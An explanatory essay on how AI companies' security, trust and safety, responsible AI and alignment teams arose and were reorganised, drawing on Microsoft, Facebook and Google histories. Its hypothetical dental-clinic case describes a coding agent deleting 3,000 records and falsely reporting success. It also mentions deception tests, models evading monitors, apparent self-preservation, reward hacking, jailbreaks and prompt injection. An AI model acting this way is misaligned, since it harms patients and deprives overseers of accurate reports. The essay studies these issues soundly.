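# How responsible AI, trust and safety, security and alignment teams merged and split

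## Four kinds of team and the harms each was set up to prevent

Technology companies and AI laboratories employ four kinds of team to prevent harm from their systems. Security teams protect a company's systems, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) from intruders and disloyal insiders. Trust and safety teams write and enforce rules to stop users from abusing a product. Responsible AI teams, which some companies call AI ethics or responsible innovation teams, examine AI systems for unfairness, lack of accountability and harm to society. Alignment teams research how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the aims their developers intend.

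The four kinds of team arose at different times, and companies have since merged, split and cut them and moved them between executives. Those changes matter more now that part of the work concerns catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or loss of human control. Such a catastrophe could result from misuse, where a person uses an AI system to cause harm, or from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

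Each kind of team starts from its own threat model, a statement of who or what could cause harm, how, and to whom. Much else about the team follows from this, including whom it hires and how it judges its success.

| | Security | Trust and safety | Responsible AI | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of danger** | An outside attacker, or an insider with access | A user who abuses the product | A biased or unaccountable system | The model itself |
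| **Recruits from** | Computer security, IT, military and intelligence services | Law, social science, engineering, law enforcement, customer support | Machine learning, social science, philosophy | Machine learning research, software engineering |
| **Daily work** | Controlling access, watching for intrusions, responding to breaches | Writing rules, reviewing reports, investigating abusers, answering police requests | Reviewing products, testing for unfairness, persuading product teams to change designs | Experiments on models, monitoring tools, tests for deception and sabotage |
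| **Counts as success** | Nobody steals, alters or blocks what the company holds | Less abuse, with quick and consistent decisions | A fairer product, or a harmful feature dropped | Evidence that a model does what its developers intend, and methods that will work on stronger models |
| **Usually answers to** | Chief information security officer | Chief executive, chief operating officer or general counsel | No settled place: research, legal or a product division | Head of research or chief scientist |

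### The teams at work

The security team has the most established methods of the four. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks the team's problem into an asset, an adversary who wants it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. At an AI company, the assets include the model weights, the training data and the computers that hold them. The adversary may be a criminal group, a foreign state or an employee.

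The people a trust and safety team works against usually have valid accounts. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, cite a definition of the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others, "often using products the way they are designed to work". The online marketplace eBay adopted the name early. According to the Trust and Safety Professional Association's chapter *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, "trust" at eBay meant trust among users and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping users safe.

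The rules a trust and safety team enforces depend on the product. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* explains that Google Search removes little, because the company wants to keep information accessible, while Google Ads enforces a much longer list of rules. The jobs also vary. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* covers policy writers, engineers, lawyers, data scientists, abuse investigators and the operations staff who run content moderation. The trust and safety functions in the UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety* ranged from 10 to 40,000 people.

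Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 of these professionals, most of them managers or directors. Of the 27 who mentioned what they had studied, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, and five computer science. One investigator described deciding which of the day's reports involved the greatest danger, whom she could help first, and whether she was applying the rules evenly to the people accused. Another expected his team to make many errors and tried to choose the ones it would regret least.

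Responsible AI staff find it harder to say when they have succeeded. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who did this work at technology companies. When interviewees offered engineers tools for measuring how a model treated different demographic groups, the engineers asked what score counted as a pass, such as 80% or 85%. Often neither law nor research provided an answer. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product.

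For alignment, the best-documented example is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Shah and Farquhar, describes it as the laboratory's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. Its members study whether a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, build tools that read its internal activity, and set up honeypots, realistic situations in which a model has a chance to commit sabotage. An early 2025 hiring notice named Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, as the team's executive sponsor. Most members could choose their own projects if they could persuade Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, that the work would plausibly help.

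Success is hard to verify here too. Shah and Farquhar concede that projects to test a model's alignment are usually either important or tractable, but not both. For example, a test that a deceptive model could not fool would be very valuable, but they do not know how to build one.

### One failure, four first questions

In a hypothetical case, a chain of dental clinics rents a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, and asks it to merge two patient databases. The agent hits an error, deletes 3,000 appointment records to clear it, and reports that every record transferred successfully. Two days later, patients start arriving for appointments whose records were deleted.

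The AI company's security team would ask whether an attacker had got in, for example by stealing a password or by hiding an instruction in a file that the agent read (prompt injection). Even if there had been no attack, the team would ask why the agent had permission to delete live records. It would propose narrower permissions, a tamper-proof log and a tested backup.

Trust and safety staff would check whether someone with a valid account had used the agent to break the rules. A clinic employee, for example, might have asked for the deletion to hide a fraud. If the staff found misuse, they would suspend the account and write a rule to catch similar requests elsewhere. Otherwise, they would probably pass the complaint to customer support.

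The responsible AI team would first ask who bears the loss and who is responsible for it. The patients never agreed to let an agent handle their appointments, and the clinic may not have known how often such agents fail. The team would propose requiring human approval before any deletion, stating the agent's limits plainly, and giving the clinic a named person to complain to.

An alignment researcher would ask why the agent claimed success when its own log recorded the deletion. Training may have rewarded reports of finished work, the instructions may have been ambiguous, or the agent may have lost track of its own actions. The most worrying possibility is that it concealed the deletion on purpose. Shah and Farquhar call this kind of inquiry model forensics, and in one real case their team found that ambiguous instructions explained what had looked like self-preservation. The researcher would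 propose a change in training and a monitor that compares what an agent reports with what it did.

The clinic needs most of these fixes, and none can replace another. Narrower permissions would have saved the records, but the company would still have an agent that misreports its work. Retraining would reduce future false reports but wouldn't restore the lost appointments. If nobody broke in and nobody broke the rules, the security team and the trust and safety team can both correctly close the case by their own standards, so the false report gets attention only if someone else is responsible for reviewing it.

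### Shared words, different meanings

The four teams can mean different things by "safety". In trust and safety, the word refers to the safety of users. Lin and colleagues use it only for unintended harm and treat deliberate attacks as a matter of security. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental garbling. It does not protect against an eavesdropper who alters the message and recomputes the number, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. However, Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety problem too.

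Safety and security each have specialists who regard the other field as a branch of their own. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats a security threat as one type of hazard, which would make security analysis part of a larger safety assessment. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that some security specialists instead see safety as part of security. The disagreement has practical consequences when a company has to decide which department will absorb the other.

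The word "adversary" causes similar trouble. To security staff, it means a person who deliberately keeps trying until an attack works. Qi and colleagues observe that an attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times. Security staff therefore plan for the worst case, while people who study accidents estimate how often faults occur. Alignment researchers also consider that the model itself may be trying to evade the monitor, which neither approach was designed to handle.

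The teams also disagree about what counts as harm or as an incident. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, produces bomb-making instructions too crude to use. Qi and colleagues describe critics who see no practical hazard in such a case. From a security perspective, it is still a failure because somebody broke the system's guardrail. A trust and safety investigator would more likely ask whether anyone was in danger. A responsible AI team may find serious harm without any single incident, such as when a model has given one group of people worse answers for months. For an alignment team, a model's attempt to deceive its overseers can be an important incident even if it fails and hurts nobody.

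"Alignment" has a loose sense and a strict one. Lin and colleagues use the loose sense when they list content moderation filters among the mechanisms for aligning AI with human values. An alignment researcher would call a filter a safeguard, because it blocks bad output without changing the model's aims. Responsible AI staff tend to ask first whose values the company has chosen.

### How red teaming reached AI

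The term "red teaming", which means attacking one's own system on purpose to find its faults, has spread further than any of these terms. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century Prussian war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. By the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was using red teams to test classified computer systems. Its staff played the attackers in Eligible Receiver 97, an unannounced Defense Department exercise in June 1997. Companies hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose, a name that aerospace engineers in the 1960s had given to specialists who looked for faults in spacecraft.

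The military practice also included organised dissent. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have mostly dropped organised dissent and test finished models without asking whether the project was sound.

In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended red teaming for AI, and Microsoft formally established its AI Red Team the same year. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how that team's work changed. The team first looked for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fooled simple classifiers. As Microsoft added chatbots to its products, the team increasingly tested for what the company calls responsible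 AI harms, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. Its members now sometimes play an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident, rather than an attacker.

Other companies used the term "red teaming" for other kinds of testing. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, most of them from trust and safety or computer security, before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic had earlier paid several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to draw harmful content from leading models. Inside a company, red-teamers may belong to the responsible AI, trust and safety or legal staff. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes the boundaries between red teaming, auditing and content moderation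 as increasingly blurred.

An outsider therefore learns little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that organisers specify what they are testing, the threat model, the vulnerability they are looking for and how they will judge success. A reader could then at least tell whether the testers were looking for stolen passwords or offensive jokes.

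### Where a team sits

A central team sits outside the product groups and serves or checks the whole company. An embedded team works inside one product group and reports to its head. Embedding a team brings it closer to the work but makes it less independent.

TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* describes the trade-off between central and embedded trust and safety teams, based on practitioners' experience, not measurements. A central team can apply the same rules to every product, and its leader may get a seat at senior meetings. But colleagues may come to see the team as a cost and an obstacle, and stop inviting it to discussions of new products. Embedded staff hear about a design while there is still time to change it. But their manager's targets are usually growth and profit, and that manager is the first to hear any warning that threatens them.

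Alignment teams also have to choose how closely to work with product teams. Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Some of its members now work closely with the Gemini teams to get their methods into released models. Microsoft's AI Red Team keeps more distance. It identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them.

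A reporting line is the chain of managers a team answers to, and it determines who sets the team's budget and who can overrule it. According to TSPA's *Reading Between the Reporting Lines*, having the head of trust and safety report to the chief executive is a sign that the company prioritises the work. Under a chief operating officer, the work may lose out when it conflicts with revenue. Under the general counsel, it may lean toward legal compliance and have little influence on new products. Some companies instead place the team in the product or information security department.

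Formal power over a launch depends on a release gate, where a named person or body must approve a model before it launches. Many of the responsible AI workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had no such gate. Product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before deployment, when a serious objection meant missing a deadline. They could not require changes, so they relied on tact and friendly middle managers. At a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms, one director outside responsible AI said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because launches already went through review.

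Some AI companies have since published frontier safety policies, rules that specify which model capabilities trigger which tests, protections or pauses. Launch reviewers can cite these rules rather than only their own opinion, but someone must still have the authority to delay a launch.

### Abolished, dispersed or moved

The word "reorganization" can describe three different events. A company abolishes a team when it ends the team's work, the staff leave or take unrelated jobs, and nobody takes over their duties. It disperses a team when the staff keep doing similar work in separate groups, without a common manager or budget. It moves a team whole when the same people continue together under a different executive.

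Headcount alone does not distinguish these cases. Dispersing a team can keep every employee but remove the only leader who could take an objection to the chief executive. Moving a whole team can look like a formality on an organisation chart, but the new executive may have different targets and less patience for delay. A team can also lose half its staff and keep its role in release decisions.

Even a mild reorganization makes work harder for people who rely on persuasion. One interviewee in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Colleagues elsewhere in the company also change roles, so a responsible AI worker who has spent a year winning over a product manager may have to start again with someone new.

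Work can also spread through a company while the original team survives. When Google published the first version of its frontier safety policy in 2024, the alignment team at Google DeepMind did much of the related work. Shah and Farquhar report that by July 2026 this work involved a huge number of teams across Google, and that their own team still existed as a unit. An outsider who saw only the scattered job titles could easily think the team had been broken up. Whether a core group still has its own leader and budget, and who can now stop a launch, are more informative than job titles.

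## How security and trust and safety became company functions, 1999–2020

The online marketplace eBay used the phrase "trust and safety" in a 1999 press release about its "SafeHarbor" programme. According to *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, the programme offered customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. In 2002 eBay appointed a former federal prosecutor to head a new team called Rules, Trust and Safety, which tried to identify fraud before any money reached the seller. The company had a commercial reason for this, since buyers who paid for goods that never came would stop using the site.

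No law required other internet companies to do the same. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, lets platforms host users' material largely without liability for it. The policy writer Dean Jackson (2025) notes in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* that the law doesn't specify how to run such a platform. Companies improvised, and TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* finds no standard pattern in how their teams developed.

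At Google, the problem first appeared in search. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, traces it to the late-1990s paper in which Larry Page and Sergey Brin described their method of ranking web pages. Page and Brin predicted that people would try to manipulate the rankings because the top position would be so valuable. Bloggers later did so by linking the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until it became the first result for the phrase. Allen gave this history in Jackson's *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (2025), a recorded conversation with the law professors Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman. He added that platforms had long employed people to keep illegal advertisements, such as those for firearms in Britain, off their sites, though nobody called that work trust and safety at the time.

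In early 2009, Twitter had two people dealing with abuse. One of them, Del Harvey, asked Citron to help her explain to her superiors what online stalking was and how much harm it did. Harvey had no name for her job except a list of what she handled: copyright, spam and hate. Facebook was also writing definitions of bullying, threats and hate speech, but kept them private. Citron recalls the alarm when someone leaked Facebook's internal manual around 2011.

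In her account, advertisers did most to turn these small groups into departments. In 2014 the press covered harassment campaigns against women in video gaming and the theft of celebrities' nude photographs. Advertisers complained that their ads appeared next to rape threats, and platforms then spent far more on moderation and published much longer rules. In Allen's experience at Facebook, employees had often been raising a problem for a year before bad publicity led anyone senior to act.

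Citron found Google the hardest company to persuade to act on intimate images posted without consent, even though employees there had handed out copies of her book. Executives told her that Google never altered search results. She considered this untrue, because the company had already lowered the ranking of a site that published police mugshots.

### How outside demands became routines

By the mid-2010s, the largest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety, according to *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026). The article draws on Citron's experience advising many of the companies, sometimes before they had a trust and safety department, and on Waldman's field research into how technology companies turn legal requirements into procedures and organisation charts. They argue that companies' internal organisation,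 as well as money, helps explain what happened to trust and safety.

Their explanation rests on legal endogeneity, a theory the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed from her work on employment discrimination. According to the theory, companies help determine what the laws that regulate them mean in practice. Waldman had already applied it to privacy in his book *Industry Unbound* (2021). A company's lawyers turn the law into memos and policies, product managers turn those into plans, and engineers turn the plans into code. Waldman compares this to a game of telephone, in which the message changes at each step because each person has a different job and vocabulary.

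Suppose a law requires a platform to deal promptly with reports of harassment. A lawyer might define "promptly" as 48 hours. A product manager would plan a reporting form and a dashboard of response times, and an engineer would build them. A year later, the company could prove that it answered nearly every report on time, but it might not know whether harassment had fallen.

Waldman thinks companies sometimes do more than the least they can get away with. Some in-house lawyers see themselves as guardians of the law's purpose, while others see themselves as business people who happen to know law. An engineer who cares about that purpose will notice problems that a colleague interested only in the technical puzzle ignores. But these people need support from the company's structure. Waldman gives the example of a department head who has to ask four people for money because the department's budget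 is split among four others.

Citron and Waldman contrast two ways of organising trust and safety work. At Twitter, the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave his general counsel, Vijaya Gadde, authority to pursue healthier conversation across the company, including in product design. In the second arrangement, which they believe has become more common since 2021, one department documents that the company follows the rules. In a passage that Jackson quotes, they fear that "harms may go unaddressed if companies replace action with paperwork". They also note that companies spent decades citing their trust and safety teams as a reason not to change the law. A large team therefore had political value even when it had little influence on products.

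Jackson objects that the article says too little about politics. He thinks public pressure and the threat of regulation lay behind many of the field's achievements, and that recent harms come from companies' lack of concern for the consequences rather than from too much compliance work. The evidence is also limited, because Citron knows best the companies that asked for her help and Waldman built his account largely on privacy work. Applying his account to trust and safety is therefore partly an argument by analogy, and it is more convincing about how a rule can lose its purpose than about how often that happens.

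### Microsoft's security process

Microsoft built its best-known security routine although no law required it. In January 2002, after computer worms spread through the company's software, its chairman Bill Gates sent all employees a memo on Trustworthy Computing. Neowin's *Microsoft shuts down Trustworthy Computing (TwC) group, restructures security* quotes his aim of computing "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony". Scott Charney, who joined that year and later led the programme, summed up the memo's goals in Infosecurity Magazine's *End of an Icon* as security, privacy and reliability. Microsoft assigned these goals to a central group.

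From 2004 Microsoft required many of its products to go through the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks that runs from before the first line of code until after release. In the form that Microsoft later published, it has seven steps:

1. **Training.** Developers, testers and managers take regular courses in security.
2. **Requirements.** The project gets a security adviser, and the team agrees in advance which kinds of flaw are too serious to ship.
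3. **Design.** The team writes a threat model and removes features that would give attackers an unnecessary way in.
4. **Implementation.** Programmers avoid functions known to be unsafe and run tools that scan their code for common mistakes.
5. **Verification.** Testers feed the running program malformed data to see whether it breaks, and check the finished product against the threat model.
6. **Release.** The adviser carries out a final security review, and the team prepares a plan for handling flaws that people discover later.
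7. **Response.** After release, staff investigate reported flaws and issue fixes.

The sixth step is a release gate. If a team has not met the requirements and cannot agree on a compromise with the adviser, the adviser withholds approval and the product cannot ship. The product manager cannot override this decision, but the team can fix the problem or ask senior executives to overrule the adviser and accept the risk.

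The team and its adviser agree on the standard at the start, so the final review is less likely to turn into an argument about whether a flaw is serious. The responsible AI workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often had neither an early say nor an agreed standard.

### The break-up of Trustworthy Computing

In September 2014 Microsoft closed Trustworthy Computing as a separate group while carrying out a plan to cut about 18,000 jobs. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) reported that about 2,100 people lost their jobs in that month's round of layoffs, including an undisclosed number from the group. The remaining staff moved to the Cloud and Enterprise engineering division or the legal department.

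In a Microsoft (2014) post, Charney wrote that he had designed the change himself. He explained that the old security process suited boxed software with a new version every three years. The company now updated online services continuously, tested changes on live systems and faced attackers working for governments. He still wanted some central tools and oversight but no longer thought them sufficient. He expected the new structure to speed up decisions.

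Charney continued to lead the Trustworthy Computing team from inside Cloud and Enterprise, and the team kept company-wide responsibility for the Security Development Lifecycle. Microsoft moved privacy staff into engineering and legal groups and cut some jobs. Products still had to meet the Lifecycle's requirements before release, but the executive in charge of those requirements now worked in a division whose own products had to meet them.

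Outside experts disagreed about how much had been lost. Lemos (2014), in *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy*, reported that some worried Microsoft was giving security a lower priority. One commentator in Help Net Security's *Microsoft kills off its Trustworthy Computing Group* (2014) thought the company had mainly handled the announcement badly. The commentator credited Microsoft with huge security improvements over the previous decade but suspected that Trustworthy Computing had never been much more than marketing and lobbying.

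Those reactions date from the time of the reorganization, and later evidence is hard to tie to it. Microsoft had once made security its first priority, but in April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, called its security culture inadequate. The board had investigated a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials. The intrusion came nine years after the break-up, and Microsoft had moved much of its business to the cloud in the meantime, so the finding doesn't show whether a separate central group would have prevented the failure.

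### Facebook's security team, 2018

Facebook dispersed its security team more completely. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer, had wanted the company to disclose more about Russian misuse of its platform. PYMNTS's *Facebook's Chief Security Officer Steps Down* describes a conflict with the policy staff under Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, who preferred to disclose less. In December 2017 Facebook reassigned his daily duties, and in January it moved most of his team into groups under other executives. SiliconANGLE estimated that the department had 120 people, who went to product and infrastructure teams.

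Stamos wrote in March 2018 that he was still fully engaged, though his role had changed to emerging risks and election security. He left in August, and Facebook named no successor. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had "embedded" its security engineers, analysts and investigators in product and engineering teams (*Facebook security chief leaves after a bruising year*, 2018). In a statement carried by VietNamNet, Facebook said this had helped it detect fake accounts in new ways and stop more people from manipulating the platform.

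That may be true, but Facebook was also spending much more on the problem. By its own count, it built a worldwide safety and security staff of 35,000 after 2016. The extra people and tools could explain the better detection, regardless of who the staff reported to.

Besides having reservations about the disclosures, Stamos disagreed with making organisational changes ahead of the 2018 US midterm elections, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Daily Beast. In a memo to colleagues, he urged the company to care less about short-term growth and to listen when employees called a feature "creepy". After he left, Facebook had no chief security officer to raise such objections with other executives.

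Later in 2018, Facebook disclosed a breach affecting tens of millions of accounts, according to ITPro's *Facebook restructures security teams, displacing over 2 dozen employees*. The breach is weak evidence against embedding security staff, because Facebook had introduced the underlying flaw in July 2017, while the central team was still in place. The article mainly covers a subsequent restructuring that displaced more than two dozen security staff while Facebook sought engineers to automate manual work.

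At about the same time, Facebook was also spreading trust and safety work, much of which it called "integrity", through its product groups. Allen recalls that after the Russian campaign and the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, the company told every product team to create its own integrity team. He joined the one for Pages, the product that a Russian group had used to reach more than 100 million Americans. Allen remembers this as a "beautiful moment". In a conversation with Allen and Jackson, Waldman argued that creating teams is not enough, because a team with no route to the people in power may only make its members feel that they have a voice.

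### Facebook's civic integrity team, 2020

The civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political conflict, had about 300 people and its own leader, Samidh Chakrabarti. Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the team, said it held a review meeting of about two hours each Thursday to examine launches and unfinished projects (House January 6th Committee, *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen*, 2021).

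One case she saw there concerned Facebook groups. If the company removed a group for violence, its administrators could start another with the same name, and the system treated it as new, with no record of bad behaviour. A document from August 2020 described the problem, but people at the meeting rejected very aggressive action as infeasible because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. Haugen did not know what happened next, though a reporter told her that the company eventually did something. Her account dates from when the team was intact, so it shows that growth targets could take priority even when a central team held regular reviews.

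In early December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up the team. The Information, citing internal memos, reported that the team's members would join various teams in Central Integrity, a larger organisation under vice president Guy Rosen. Chakrabarti, who was on leave, was expected to look for another role. Fortune (2021) reported from leaked documents that Facebook had also dismantled many of its election safeguards by mid-December, while false claims about the result continued to spread.

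"We didn't dissolve that team," Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, said in an October 2021 CNN interview that Media Matters (2021) transcribed. She said Facebook had made it part of a bigger team so that staff working on elections and on COVID-19 could share methods such as information labels, and that the number of people working on these issues had grown.

Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, defended Facebook's wider election effort without mentioning the civic integrity team. He wrote that Facebook had removed some emergency measures gradually as warning signs faded and had kept many others until the inauguration. He called it absurd to blame the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 on how the company had handled those measures. His account does not necessarily contradict Fortune's, since Facebook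 could have dropped many safeguards while keeping many others.

Haugen drew a harsher conclusion. She told an interviewer that she stopped trusting Facebook to "invest what needs to be invested" in preventing harm when it broke up her team, as Gordon and Ortutay reported. She later copied internal documents and gave them to Congress and regulators. She accused the company of repeatedly choosing profit over safety in her written statement to the Senate (2021). Facebook called her allegations misleading and, according to Good Morning America (2021), stressed that she had worked there for less than two years and managed nobody. Her seniority is relevant to her claims about what top executives intended, but much less so to her account of what happened to her own team.

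Allen told Jackson that in early 2021 about half of the people working on civic integrity learned that Facebook had no integrity job for them and that they should find other work in the company. He had left in 2019, so he knew this from former colleagues, some of whom helped to start the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people in the field. His account and Bickert's could both be right, if the larger organisation grew while fewer of its staff worked on elections. A later count gives some support to this. By the 2022 midterms, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*, roughly 60 people focused mainly on elections, compared with a core team of more than 300 from across the company in 2020.

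None of this establishes that the reorganization contributed to the Capitol attack. The team had lost some arguments while it existed, and many causes of the attack lay outside Facebook. The timing was still risky because people were changing managers and duties during the contested transfer of power that, by Rosen's account, the company had spent two years preparing for.

### What embedding had shown by 2020

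By 2020, companies had a good practical reason to embed security staff. As Charney rightly argued, a review designed for three-year release cycles could not keep up with software that changed every day. His arrangement also shows that a company can embed staff and keep common rules, because Microsoft still had one security process for all its products, including a point at which someone could hold a release. When Facebook publicly explained in 2018 where its security staff would sit, it did not name anyone to take over the chief security officer's role.

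In the civic integrity case, staff moved into a larger central organisation rather than product teams, but they still lost their separate leader. Keeping a team central therefore does not guarantee that its original subject will keep a senior advocate or that its staff will keep working on it.

There is much less evidence on whether any of these changes made users safer. Microsoft and Facebook explained their reasons and pointed to new staff and tools, while former employees described arguments they had lost. Neither company is known to have published how often product managers overruled security or integrity staff before and after the changes, or how long serious warnings took to reach an executive.

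## Separate groups for AI ethics and AI alignment, 2014–2021

While Microsoft and Facebook were rearranging their security staff, AI laboratories were setting up two newer kinds of team, responsible AI and alignment. Responsible AI teams grew out of a worry that automated decisions were already treating people unfairly, and alignment teams out of a worry that future systems would pursue goals nobody intended. Both worries attracted attention in 2014, but from different people.

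That year Moritz Hardt, now a computer science professor, and a colleague from Princeton started a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. They were thinking of algorithms that decide who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that their peers at first mostly assumed that algorithms, unlike people, weren't biased. By 2016 the workshop filled a hall at New York University's law school and drew officials from the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission.

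Also in 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI far more capable than people. That year Google bought DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had long worried about such systems, and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics board.

Some researchers chose early between the concerns of AI ethics and those of AI alignment. Timnit Gebru, then a doctoral student at Stanford, counted six Black people among the 8,500 attending the field's main conference in 2016. She wrote afterwards that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about a closed and arrogant AI community.

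### The first corporate ethics groups

Margaret Mitchell became interested in AI ethics through errors in her own work at Microsoft. One of her image-captioning systems described a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". In another test, a system labelled a fire at an oil depot "great view". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full time, and in late 2017 she formed a small Ethical AI team inside Google Brain, an AI laboratory at the company.

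Google had just begun to publish on fairness and was nervous about it. According to Simonite, managers held up the company's first paper on the subject for months. Mitchell chose smile detection for her first paper there partly because smiles seemed harmless, and she still had to attend several meetings with lawyers about how to discuss race and gender.

Gebru had meanwhile joined a Microsoft research group. In February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The software was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. One of the products tested was Microsoft's, and Gebru had given her managers little warning. A product manager questioned her about the study, but her laboratory put a newspaper article about it on its homepage. Gebru joined Google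 that September as co-leader of Mitchell's team.

The team had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists. It mainly did research and could not block product releases, so it influenced products by persuasion. One member noticed that Gmail's suggested replies referred to an engineer as "he" and privately told an engineer on the project, which eventually led Google to drop gendered pronouns from the feature. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to recognizing public figures and to sell it only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs with fewer restrictions. When product groups had no engineers to spare, Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself.

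In January 2019 the team introduced Model Cards, short documents that describe how well a model performs and under what conditions it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted them. Other groups at Google, including a Responsible Innovation team in the global affairs division, also worked on AI safeguards but had closer ties to the company's business.

Microsoft assigned advice and rule-making to separate groups. In 2017 it set up the Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee, whose members were specialists from across the company who advised its leaders on difficult cases. Eric Horvitz, the senior Microsoft researcher who chaired it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice. In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI within its legal department, led by the lawyer Natasha Crampton. The office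 wrote company-wide rules and handled reviews of sensitive uses. Microsoft's ethics groups could therefore reach senior executives without going through a research manager.

In October 2017, DeepMind announced a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society, led by Verity Harding and Sean Legassick. Three months earlier, the UK's privacy regulator had ruled that a London hospital trust broke data protection law by sharing patient records with DeepMind. The unit's stated topics ranged from fairness and jobs to the management of AI risk, and its outside fellows included Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle. Some of these topics overlapped with alignment, but DeepMind kept its technical safety researchers in a different team.

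### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Google Brain, where Mitchell set up her team, had already produced one of the founding papers of alignment research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five problems that machine learning researchers could start working on immediately. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI.

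The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. An accident can begin in one of three places. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, or may have trained the system on too little or the wrong experience. The authors illustrate the five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

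- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people can't check every item.
- **Safe exploration.** While experimenting with ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
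- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned its habits in one kind of building and does damage in another.

Nobody can list everything a robot should avoid breaking, such as a vase, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers limiting side effects with a general penalty for changing the world. The simplest version measures the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the room's current state, *sᵢ*, and its starting state, *s*₀, and subtracts more reward as that distance grows. But a robot trained this way would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This also fails in some cases, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

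"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, deliberately avoided the extreme superintelligence scenarios that Bostrom had written about. It argued that discussing them could lead to imprecise speculation, and that research on practical faults would help with both near and distant risks. This made AI safety more respectable among machine learning researchers, who could run experiments on it without taking a position on whether superintelligence threatened humanity.

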